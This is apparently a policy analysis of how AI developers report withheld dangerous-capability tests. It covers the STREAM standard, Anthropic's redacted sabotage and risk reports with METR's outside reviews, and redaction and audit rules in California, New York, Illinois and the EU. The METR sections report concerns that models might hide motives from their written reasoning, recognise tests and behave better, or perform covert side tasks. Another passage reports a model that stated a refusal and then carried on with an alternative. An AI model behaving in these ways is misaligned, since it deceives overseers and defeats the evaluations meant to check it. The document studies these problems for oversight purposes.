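The same paper shows how easily such versions get mixed up. It adds expert scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro to demonstrate the value of a human baseline. The virologists' scores come from the harder version of the test and Gemini's from the easier one. The caption explains this, but anyone who looks only at the bars will overestimate Gemini's lead.

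### Grades for three model reports

That paper, from October 2025, contains grades for the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro model reports. Its three authors also helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded separately, then all three discussed the differences and voted if they could not agree. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams before finalising them.

According to the paper, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. The paper may have swapped the totals of 20 and 23, because an open-ended test like OpenAI's ProtocolQA should have at least 22 applicable criteria. This makes little difference, since neither the o3 report nor the Claude 4 report would reach 60% either way.

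At least one report met each of 8 criteria in full, and for another 8 the best report met the criterion only in part. Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying each other. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its other models, so readers could see steady progress but not how it compared with experts. Adding the human scores shows that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, subject to the mismatch on the virology test.

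No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving a sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning. The danger of publishing details could explain the first two omissions, and STREAM offers a way around it. It doesn't explain the third well, because a developer can publish its conditions for a higher risk level without publishing any biology. STREAM suggests another reason, that holistic judgements are hard to register in advance. It proposes that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which they could revise later.

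These grades cover only three reports, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The companies were already among the most open, and some others published too little to grade. So the grades are a reasonable guide to what good reports lacked at the time, but a poor guide to today's reports. It is also uncertain whether graders who did not write the standard would agree with them. McCaslin and colleagues had five people try a late draft on two model reports and clarified the wording afterwards, but they do not report how closely the five agreed, a figure they ask developers to provide when people grade a test.

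### One document and one willing reviewer

STREAM gives a developer credit only for what it prints in the model report itself. Even if a benchmark's own paper includes a human baseline, the developer has to repeat it. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place so that they don't miss anything important. Repeating information works well for short facts such as the number of questions, but less well for long lists of settings in reports that already exceed 200 pages, and every copy can fall out of date. A link to a permanent run record, like the one for the 48-question test, would be a better trace link than a copied list, but it would earn no credit under version 1.

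A more serious weakness of the rule for hazardous details is that it depends on someone outside the company who is able and willing to sign. The reviewer needs to understand the biology, know how to get the best performance out of a model, and have enough time. If a developer finds nobody suitable, it loses marks for a detail it was right to withhold. STREAM also requires the reviewer to be independent but does not set a test of independence, so a developer that finds an undemanding reviewer gets full marks.

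Outside reviewers in this field are often not very independent. The experts who assessed AI companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) considered external reviews of frontier risks "far from independent". SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that access varies by developer and that companies often set the scope of testing themselves. A reviewer who saw only what the developer chose to show could sign an accurate statement that omits the main problem.

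Two of STREAM's eight authors work at SecureBio and two at METR, and the rule creates demand for the kind of work both organisations do. That is a reason for some caution, though the 23 experts included people from the companies that would have to follow the rule.

### Beyond benchmarks

Version 1 covers only benchmarks, although developers also rely on red-teaming and on uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI help and others attempt it without. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies and added preliminary advice on reporting them. Many of the problems concern the participants. A company that recruits its own employees may get participants with more technical skill than the attackers it worries about. Members of the group without AI can use a chatbot at home. In a shared laboratory, one person's contaminated equipment can spoil another's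 samples. An uplift study can be fairly open even if its task is secret, because the developer could still report recruitment, pay, monitoring and known breaches of the rules.

Agentic tests need a better record of refusals. STREAM asks developers to disclose how far refusals affected a test, for instance by counting refused questions. SecureBio found that this count can mislead when a model works through a long task. On one of nine protein-design tasks, the GPT-5.5 version stated a refusal in every run but then continued with an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria, so it scored above zero. Dropping those runs would hide what the model produced, and counting only refusals would make it look safer than it was. SecureBio reported both the raw accuracy and the accuracy without refusals.

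Government bodies are working on the same problems. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, treats uplift studies, expert capability tests and agentic tests as separate types of evaluation, and refers readers elsewhere for details of agentic tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what a test is for and to document its metrics, datasets and protocols. This advice overlaps with STREAM but is much less specific, and a developer could follow it without giving a threshold.

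It is unclear whether any developer has formally adopted STREAM, or whether a second version is coming. SecureBio, an evaluator, has made a clearer commitment to AEF-1, which it helped write and applies to every model assessment. It also plans to disclose which of its tests are private, shared with collaborators or public. Its GPT-5.5 report already gives numbers of questions, runs, refusals and expert comparisons for tests whose questions are not public.

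## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and their outside reviewers

Anthropic has tried something close to STREAM's third-party statement with its risk reports, in which it makes its case for how much risk its models pose. METR read the full text of two of these reports and published its opinion of the redactions, then reviewed one section of a third. Nearly all of this work concerned sabotage and automated research, not weapons, so it is better evidence about how outside review works than about any biological claim.

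### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for duties it expected to have later under its own safety policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they weren't arguing that the risk was below a level set in advance.

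In the report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted passages that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR saw all the redacted text, as did Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team and its technical employees more broadly.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR received in addition to the report's full text: a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's review, samples of alignment test data, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic's staff also answered questions in writing and on calls.

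Anthropic asked METR to assess the scope of the redactions, the public reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR did not say how many there were but called them relatively small. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ, and the status of internal research. METR agreed with the reasons and thought the balance reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gives readers some assurance that nothing else is missing from the text.

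Only two of the redacted subjects affected METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. (Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods.) The other was the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR asked for a public summary, and Anthropic added some details on Opus 4.1 and a statement that it had shared the compute estimate. METR then accepted, based on redacted information, that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. Readers have to rely on METR for this part of the argument, and METR relied on Anthropic for the compute estimates because it could not directly verify them.

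If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave its motives out, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence that the model is harmless. Anthropic first told METR that its models had been under negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR still thought that Opus 4 could have misaligned motives that never appeared in its written reasoning, but it considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low.

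An earlier draft of METR's review had 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes to training that make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They did not endorse every concern and thought more time would have settled some disagreements.

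### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives the same two general reasons for redaction and attaches a footnote to each redacted passage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five such passages, four labelled "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

METR disagreed slightly with two of the labels. It said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety passage also concerned operational security, the protection of the company's own systems. Only someone with the full text could have made these corrections. Readers probably defer more to "public safety" than to a company's commercial interests. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic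 and tell the public little about the risk. It added that some information from one of them could be published with little downside.

The number five understates how much evidence is private. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and many of the answers contained facts that were never in the report, so nobody had to redact them. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included those facts. A developer could therefore publish a report with no redactions and still keep most of the evidence private.

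METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections to Anthropic's argument. First, the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, which would weaken the evidence that it has no dangerous goals. Second, Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

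In the report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR checked the system card and found that five of the 16 had first given a positive answer, then changed it after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Few readers would have compared the two documents, but any who did could have found the discrepancy, since both are public.

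The survey would be thin evidence even without the follow-up. If the 16 were a random sample of a larger staff, the highest share *p* of believers that would still produce no positive answers 5% of the time is given by

(1 − *p*)¹⁶ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.17

About one colleague in six could therefore have disagreed with the reported result.

Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's normal training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. It remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the first, which judges the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Readers can compare the two reviews to distinguish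 Anthropic's original argument from the one it made with METR's help.

### Conclusions that rest on private evidence

METR tries to tell readers wherever redacted text or private correspondence influenced its opinion. If private information led METR to drop an objection, the objection stays in the review with the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence". If the information only made an objection less serious, METR says so.

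Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR disagreed, citing its own tests, which it called very uncertain, and private information about "the changes in scale and training". It concluded that "we can't draw strong alignment assurance from Opus 4.5's behaviors".

Readers can learn from this sentence what the private information was about and that it counted against Anthropic's public argument. METR classed the issue as minor, so it did not threaten the overall conclusion. The size of the change and how far METR relied on the private information rather than its own tests are still secret. Readers therefore can't reproduce METR's judgement, but they have good reason to give less weight to the comparison with Opus 4.5. A similar sentence would be useful in the Opus 5.5 system card, where Anthropic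 bases its claim about novel weapons on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1.

METR's other references to private information vary in how much they reveal.

| Subject | What METR published | What remains private |
|---|---|---|
| A search for training tasks that reward power-seeking | The search failed on 4% of the tasks; Anthropic's staff did a basic check of those | The details of the check |
| A test of covert side tasks | The test had faults, and the true score was probably lower than the reported one | What the faults were |
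| Why Opus 4.6 refuses safety research less often than earlier models | Anthropic has an explanation that satisfied METR | The explanation |
| A test of very rare bad behaviour | Opus 4.6 performed poorly | Little, because Anthropic added information on this to the revised report |

The lower covert-task score made METR slightly less worried about the model, but the faults made it slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems. A bare statement that METR had seen the evidence and was satisfied would have hidden its concern about the other experiments.

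### The May 2026 review

Anthropic's first full Risk Report, also from February 2026, covered several kinds of risk. METR reviewed only the section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone.

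The section relied on another survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. It still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

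METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists its private evidence, some of which came from the earlier review: the five redacted passages, the internal review and the answers to METR's questions. METR seems to have had no particular redactions to judge this time. The problems it found were in the survey and the reasoning based on it, so a review limited to redactions would have missed them.

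### The rules in Anthropic's scaling policy

The practice needed rules once the reports became regular. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has one section on publication and redactions and another on external review. The external review section covers how Anthropic selects reviewers, what they get access to and when, and what their reviews should contain.

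The policy also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic's record of changes, version 3.2 of 29 April 2026 authorises the Trust to request external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, so Anthropic can no longer choose them alone. It also requires regular briefings for the Trust. Anthropic uses the word "request", though some press reports describe the power as a right to demand a review.

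According to an article on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic must also disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, and it may divide the review of the full text among several outside reviewers. Dividing the work makes sense for dual-use material, because a biologist can read the biology section without learning how the company protects its models. But perhaps nobody outside the company would then read the whole report. The biology reviewer might accept an argument that depends on a safeguard without knowing that another reviewer had found a flaw in that safeguard.

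### August 2026

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the report covered events up to 15 July and that the Trust had not used its power to request a review. He wanted the Trust to request one next time, at minimum. He thought well of the report overall because Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have kept quiet, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reviewer could have given him some reason to presume this.

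Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5, spent 24 minutes reviewing a draft of the report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew.

Its review, which Anthropic published, called the draft candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that the review ranked among the most informative about the model's alignment, although the company could have published an abstracted version.

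The last criticism covers two of METR's criteria: the balance between secrecy and transparency, and the importance of the missing text. A reader who knows only that Anthropic removed an incident might assume it was trivial. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that with more time it could have addressed the first two in more detail. As far as The Next Web reported, Anthropic kept the incident secret.

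The model's review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about the report's main change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the estimate because it was less certain.

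The report clears up an earlier question about the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change was therefore substantive, and the models might have met the old threshold. Mowshowitz thought substitution was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one.

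### The biological and chemical evidence

METR's reviews do not cover biological weapons. The pilot report explicitly left out help with them, and the May review dealt with a different section of the February report from the one on novel chemical and biological weapons. That section is about seven pages long, and three of those pages cover what the models could do and how people used them.

SecureBio has published its own report on a recent Anthropic risk report. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), a critique of the Mythos 5.1 system card, recommends that major releases get at least the kind of outside review described in SecureBio's report. An outside assessor would see all the non-public data behind the company's decision and get answers to follow-up questions, then publish its own conclusion about the risk. This would bring the assessor closer to the underlying evidence than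 reading redacted passages does, because a redacted passage is still the developer's account of its data.

The critique accepts that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Its main objection is that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks. Anthropic's finding depended mostly on the opinions of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons.

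The critique also questions the automated test of RNA sequence design. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which cost $50. At the critique's assumed wage of $150 to $250 an hour, the human time cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The critique itself estimates that the resources differed by 2 to 10 times. Either way, the model might have scored higher with a larger budget. Anthropic could let an outsider rerun the test with more tokens and publish only the change in the score, which would reveal nothing about the task.

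The August report disclosed a gap in safeguards that the February report had missed. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic did not run its biological safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. Anthropic admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

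To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and others had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testing. They found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations and nothing clearly concerning.

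Readers can follow these numbers but can't tell how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would not help much. Even if 3,000 random exchanges were all harmless, the usual 95% limit of 3/*n* would allow up to one bad exchange per thousand, or 133,000 in total. A better check would mix in conversations that experts have already judged concerning and count how many the model flags. If it flagged all 100 out of 100, it would probably miss fewer than 3% of similar conversations. A body like SecureBio could run this check and publish the count without releasing the conversations.

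### Choice of reviewer, time and access

All these reviews are open to the objection that Anthropic chose the reviewer and decided what to show it. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. METR disclosed this right and wants future agreements to allow only redactions. A veto is dangerous because the public sees only the reviews the company doesn't block. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

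Anthropic does not seem to have abused its control over publication. It made no changes to METR's 2025 review. In 2026 METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reported that it had done so. Two months later METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR agreed with Anthropic's final conclusion every time, so the arrangement has not yet been tested with a reviewer who thinks the risk is high and wants to say so.

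Reviewers have also had little time. METR had about ten weeks for the pilot but interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's written answers. For the Opus 4.6 report, it sent Anthropic a draft after two weeks and finished a week later. Reviewers of a periodic report could reasonably have longer, since no product launch has to wait for them. They can also consider how a model has performed since its release. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. Such evidence can improve the next report, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

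The hardest objection is that a reviewer can't assess evidence it doesn't know about. METR's best reply is the assurance checklist it used in the pilot, in which it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had held back nothing its researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities. METR also asked that employees be able to read the answers, and arranged to interview some who had not yet seen them. Anthropic would have had to make a false written statement that its own staff could recognise in order to hide something important. METR has not been able to publish the answers, so the public knows only the questions and that Anthropic completed the checklist.

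A checklist deters concealment, but it can't reveal a problem that nobody in the company has noticed. In February, Anthropic did not know that its safeguards were off for the contractors, so it would have answered a question about them wrongly in good faith. After finding the gap, it wrote that it now considered similar problems more likely. A reviewer can find such problems only by searching for them, which requires access to internal messages, code and records. In August, Anthropic gave its own model that access for 24 minutes, but the model is not an independent reviewer. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which would let them do the same kind of search.

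## What the law requires when a safety document is redacted

Anthropic chose to let METR read its redacted passages. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer to keep such passages but not to show them to an outside reviewer. The governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same wording on redaction. In the European Union, by contrast, the regulator sees much more than the public does.

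SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, including most of the duties that concern evidence.

### California's SB 53

A frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report no later than the release. The basic contents are the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

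- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its frontier AI framework, a published document on how it manages such risks

The developer can put all of this in a system card. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with making or releasing a biological or chemical weapon as one route to such an incident, so claims based on withheld biology tests fall within its subject matter.

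The law requires far less detail than STREAM does. It does not define "summary" or require developers to give the number of questions, the threshold or the model version. Two sentences might be enough for the 48-question test. Legislators encouraged developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports, but expressly did not require it.

A developer may redact a document it publishes under the law only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

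The redaction labels in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report are close to what this rule requires. METR checked those labels against the full text, but SB 53 does not assign anyone to make such checks, so a wrong label would probably go unnoticed.

The rule also applies only to information that the developer has removed from a document. If the developer never put the 48 questions in its system card, it has not redacted them and has no duty under this rule to describe or keep them. A developer that publishes a short, unredacted summary can therefore reveal less than one that publishes a long, heavily redacted report, and has less to keep.

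### False and misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The word "misleading" matters for withheld tests because a developer can mislead readers with correct figures. For example, a card would make a misleading claim if it accurately reported a score of 28 out of 48 as evidence of inability but didn't mention that the other 20 answers were all refusals.

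Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The ban on certain statements covers every frontier developer, but only large developers face the penalty. They can be fined for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report a serious incident or failing to follow their own framework. That list does not clearly include failing to keep the unredacted information. A developer that deleted its redacted passages after a year would break the law, but the Attorney General might have trouble fining it for the deletion itself.

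### Who can demand the full version

SB 53 gives no one an express right to see the unredacted text. The Attorney General could presumably use general investigative powers or request the text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to look. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, rather than full copies, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

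California had considered a stronger rule in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given the Attorney General access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol and required the developer to keep that protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. SB 53 was also stronger in an earlier draft, which required a yearly independent audit from 2030, with a summary of each audit for the Attorney General, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

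Employees can also bring evidence to the authorities. A developer may not prevent staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from giving information to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. This protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Someone who knew that a redaction hid a bad result could therefore report it, but this depends on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to do so.

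From 2027, SB 53 requires annual public reports on safety incidents and employees' disclosures, but not on requests for unredacted text. The public may therefore never learn whether the Attorney General has asked to see a redacted passage.

### New York's first version and its replacement

The law New York originally passed came much closer to protecting the evidence. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their risk assessments. The records had to be detailed enough for a third party to replicate the testing procedure, and developers had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

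Replicating the 48-question test would require the questions, the grading method and the settings, but not necessarily the transcripts, since a second tester would generate new ones. The law also let the Attorney General read the developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. That right did not cover the test records, so even this version gave the state no express right to see the 48 questions.

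New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's SB 53. The new article dropped the duty to keep replicable test records and the Attorney General's right to read the safety protocol. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

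Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's transparency reports as identical. New York's redaction rule also permits redactions for the same reasons as California's and sets the same five-year period. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's final law does not require audits or protect whistleblowers.

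New York has a power that California lacks. Its law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. That office could perhaps restore some of what the amendment removed, for instance by requiring developers to report the size, threshold and refusal count of each withheld test. The wording includes reporting and publication but not retention, so a rule requiring developers to keep transcripts would be harder to justify.

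### Illinois and its auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also repeats most of SB 53, but from 1 January 2028 it requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, whose review must include the redacted material. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), published after the governor signed the act in July, found no equivalent duty in California or New York law.

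The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of all material the developer published under the act. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result.

The auditor has to determine whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the transparency rules, the ban on misleading statements and the rule that redactions must be necessary. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask whether "public safety" was an accurate label for a redaction, or whether a claim that a model could not do something fairly represented the test behind it. The auditor might need the test transcripts to check such a claim, and could argue that they were "reasonably necessary". A developer that wanted a narrow audit would argue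 that its compliance documents were enough.

Auditors also might not understand the biology. The act requires experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, who could be AI specialists with no knowledge of virology. They could confirm that 28 of 48 answers matched the answer key but not that the key was right. STREAM's procedure, in which an independent party vouches for a specific withheld detail, addresses that problem better.

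The audit report must describe the methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the description is left unredacted, readers can tell whether the auditor read the test transcripts or only a policy document.

The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General can request the audit report, but the developer may still redact it for the usual reasons. The act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, but they did not provide a procedure for obtaining them.

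The act also lets the developer forbid the auditor from taking notes, copying material or removing it from the premises. These restrictions make sense for dangerous biology, but they may leave the auditor with no record of the evidence. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, but does not have to keep everything the auditor saw.

Illinois also requires developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A public run record like the one for the 48-question test would serve this purpose, but the act does not specify which format to use or require the fields in that record. It is not entirely clear when the duty begins. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives January 2028 for both transparency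 reporting and audits, but the act's text applies that date only to the frameworks and the audits. The act as a whole takes effect a year earlier.

### The European Union's model report

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they must also give the office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what they send.

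The model report covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks. For each relevant evaluation, it has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. This gives a regulator more access to the test data than any of the three state laws does.

Five samples would be a good check for some faults in the 48-question test and a poor one for others. If the model refused 20 of the 48 questions, the chance that a random five would include no refusals is

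(28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24)/(48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) ≈ 0.057

so the AI Office would see at least one refusal about 94% of the time. If the problem was a single wrong answer in the key, the chance of that question being among the five would be only 5/48, or about 10%.

If publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, signatories publish a summary of the model report rather than the full report, and they may remove sensitive details. An EU reader who wants more will usually have to rely on the system card.

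The EU's Code of Practice sets a longer retention period than the American states do. Its transparency chapter requires developers to keep general technical documentation for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers of the riskiest models have additional documentation duties under the safety chapter, as AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* notes. These include keeping a detailed description of their evaluations and results, also for ten years. A detailed description is more than a summary, but a developer could write one without saving every transcript.

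The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules for new models since August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The later deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

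### The four regimes compared

| Regime | What the developer publishes | What it must keep | Who may see more | Maximum cost of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Redacted information, for five years | No one by express right | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | The same | No one by express right, though a state office can add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
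| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The same in machine-readable form, with a redacted audit report | Redacted information, for five years; the full audit report, for deployment plus five years | The auditor | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU, Code of Practice and AI Act | A summary of the model report, where necessary | Technical documentation, including a description of evaluations, for ten years | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

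The penalties in the last column apply to somewhat different conduct. The state penalties apply to misleading statements to the public, among other violations. The EU fine applies to breaches of the AI Act and to misleading answers to the Commission's requests, so a misleading sentence in a system card would not automatically lead to a fine.

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue is $600 million, while a $1 million penalty is 0.005%. The $1 million penalty is unlikely to deter such a developer by itself, though a court's finding that the company misled the public about a weapons risk could hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

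### The 48-question test five years later

Suppose a developer releases a model in all four places on 1 March 2028. In the system card, the developer claims that the model cannot give expert-level help with laboratory troubleshooting. One paragraph, redacted for public safety, contains the score of 28 out of 48, the 60% threshold and a full sample question. The remaining questions, the answer key and the transcripts are in separate files. The developer withdraws the model on 1 March 2030. In February 2033 a former employee alleges that all 20 of the model's failures were refusals to answer.

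In California and New York, the developer should still have the redacted paragraph. If the Attorney General obtains it, the state will learn the score and the threshold, but not whether the model failed or refused. The transcripts would show which, and the state could demand them if they still existed. If the five-year retention period runs from publication, it would have ended by April 2033, and the developer could have deleted the paragraph too.

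Illinois would have the audit reports as well. The developer would have to keep each full report until at least March 2035, five years after it withdrew the model. A report might contain the answer if the auditor had read the transcripts and written down the number of refusals, but it would not help if the auditor had checked only that the developer followed its own procedures.

The AI Office would be in the best position to check the claim. It would have received the model report before the release, and the five samples would probably include a refusal. The developer would have to keep its description of the evaluation until 2038, and the Commission could ask for further information. If the developer still had the model and the questions, the Commission could also have someone run the test again.

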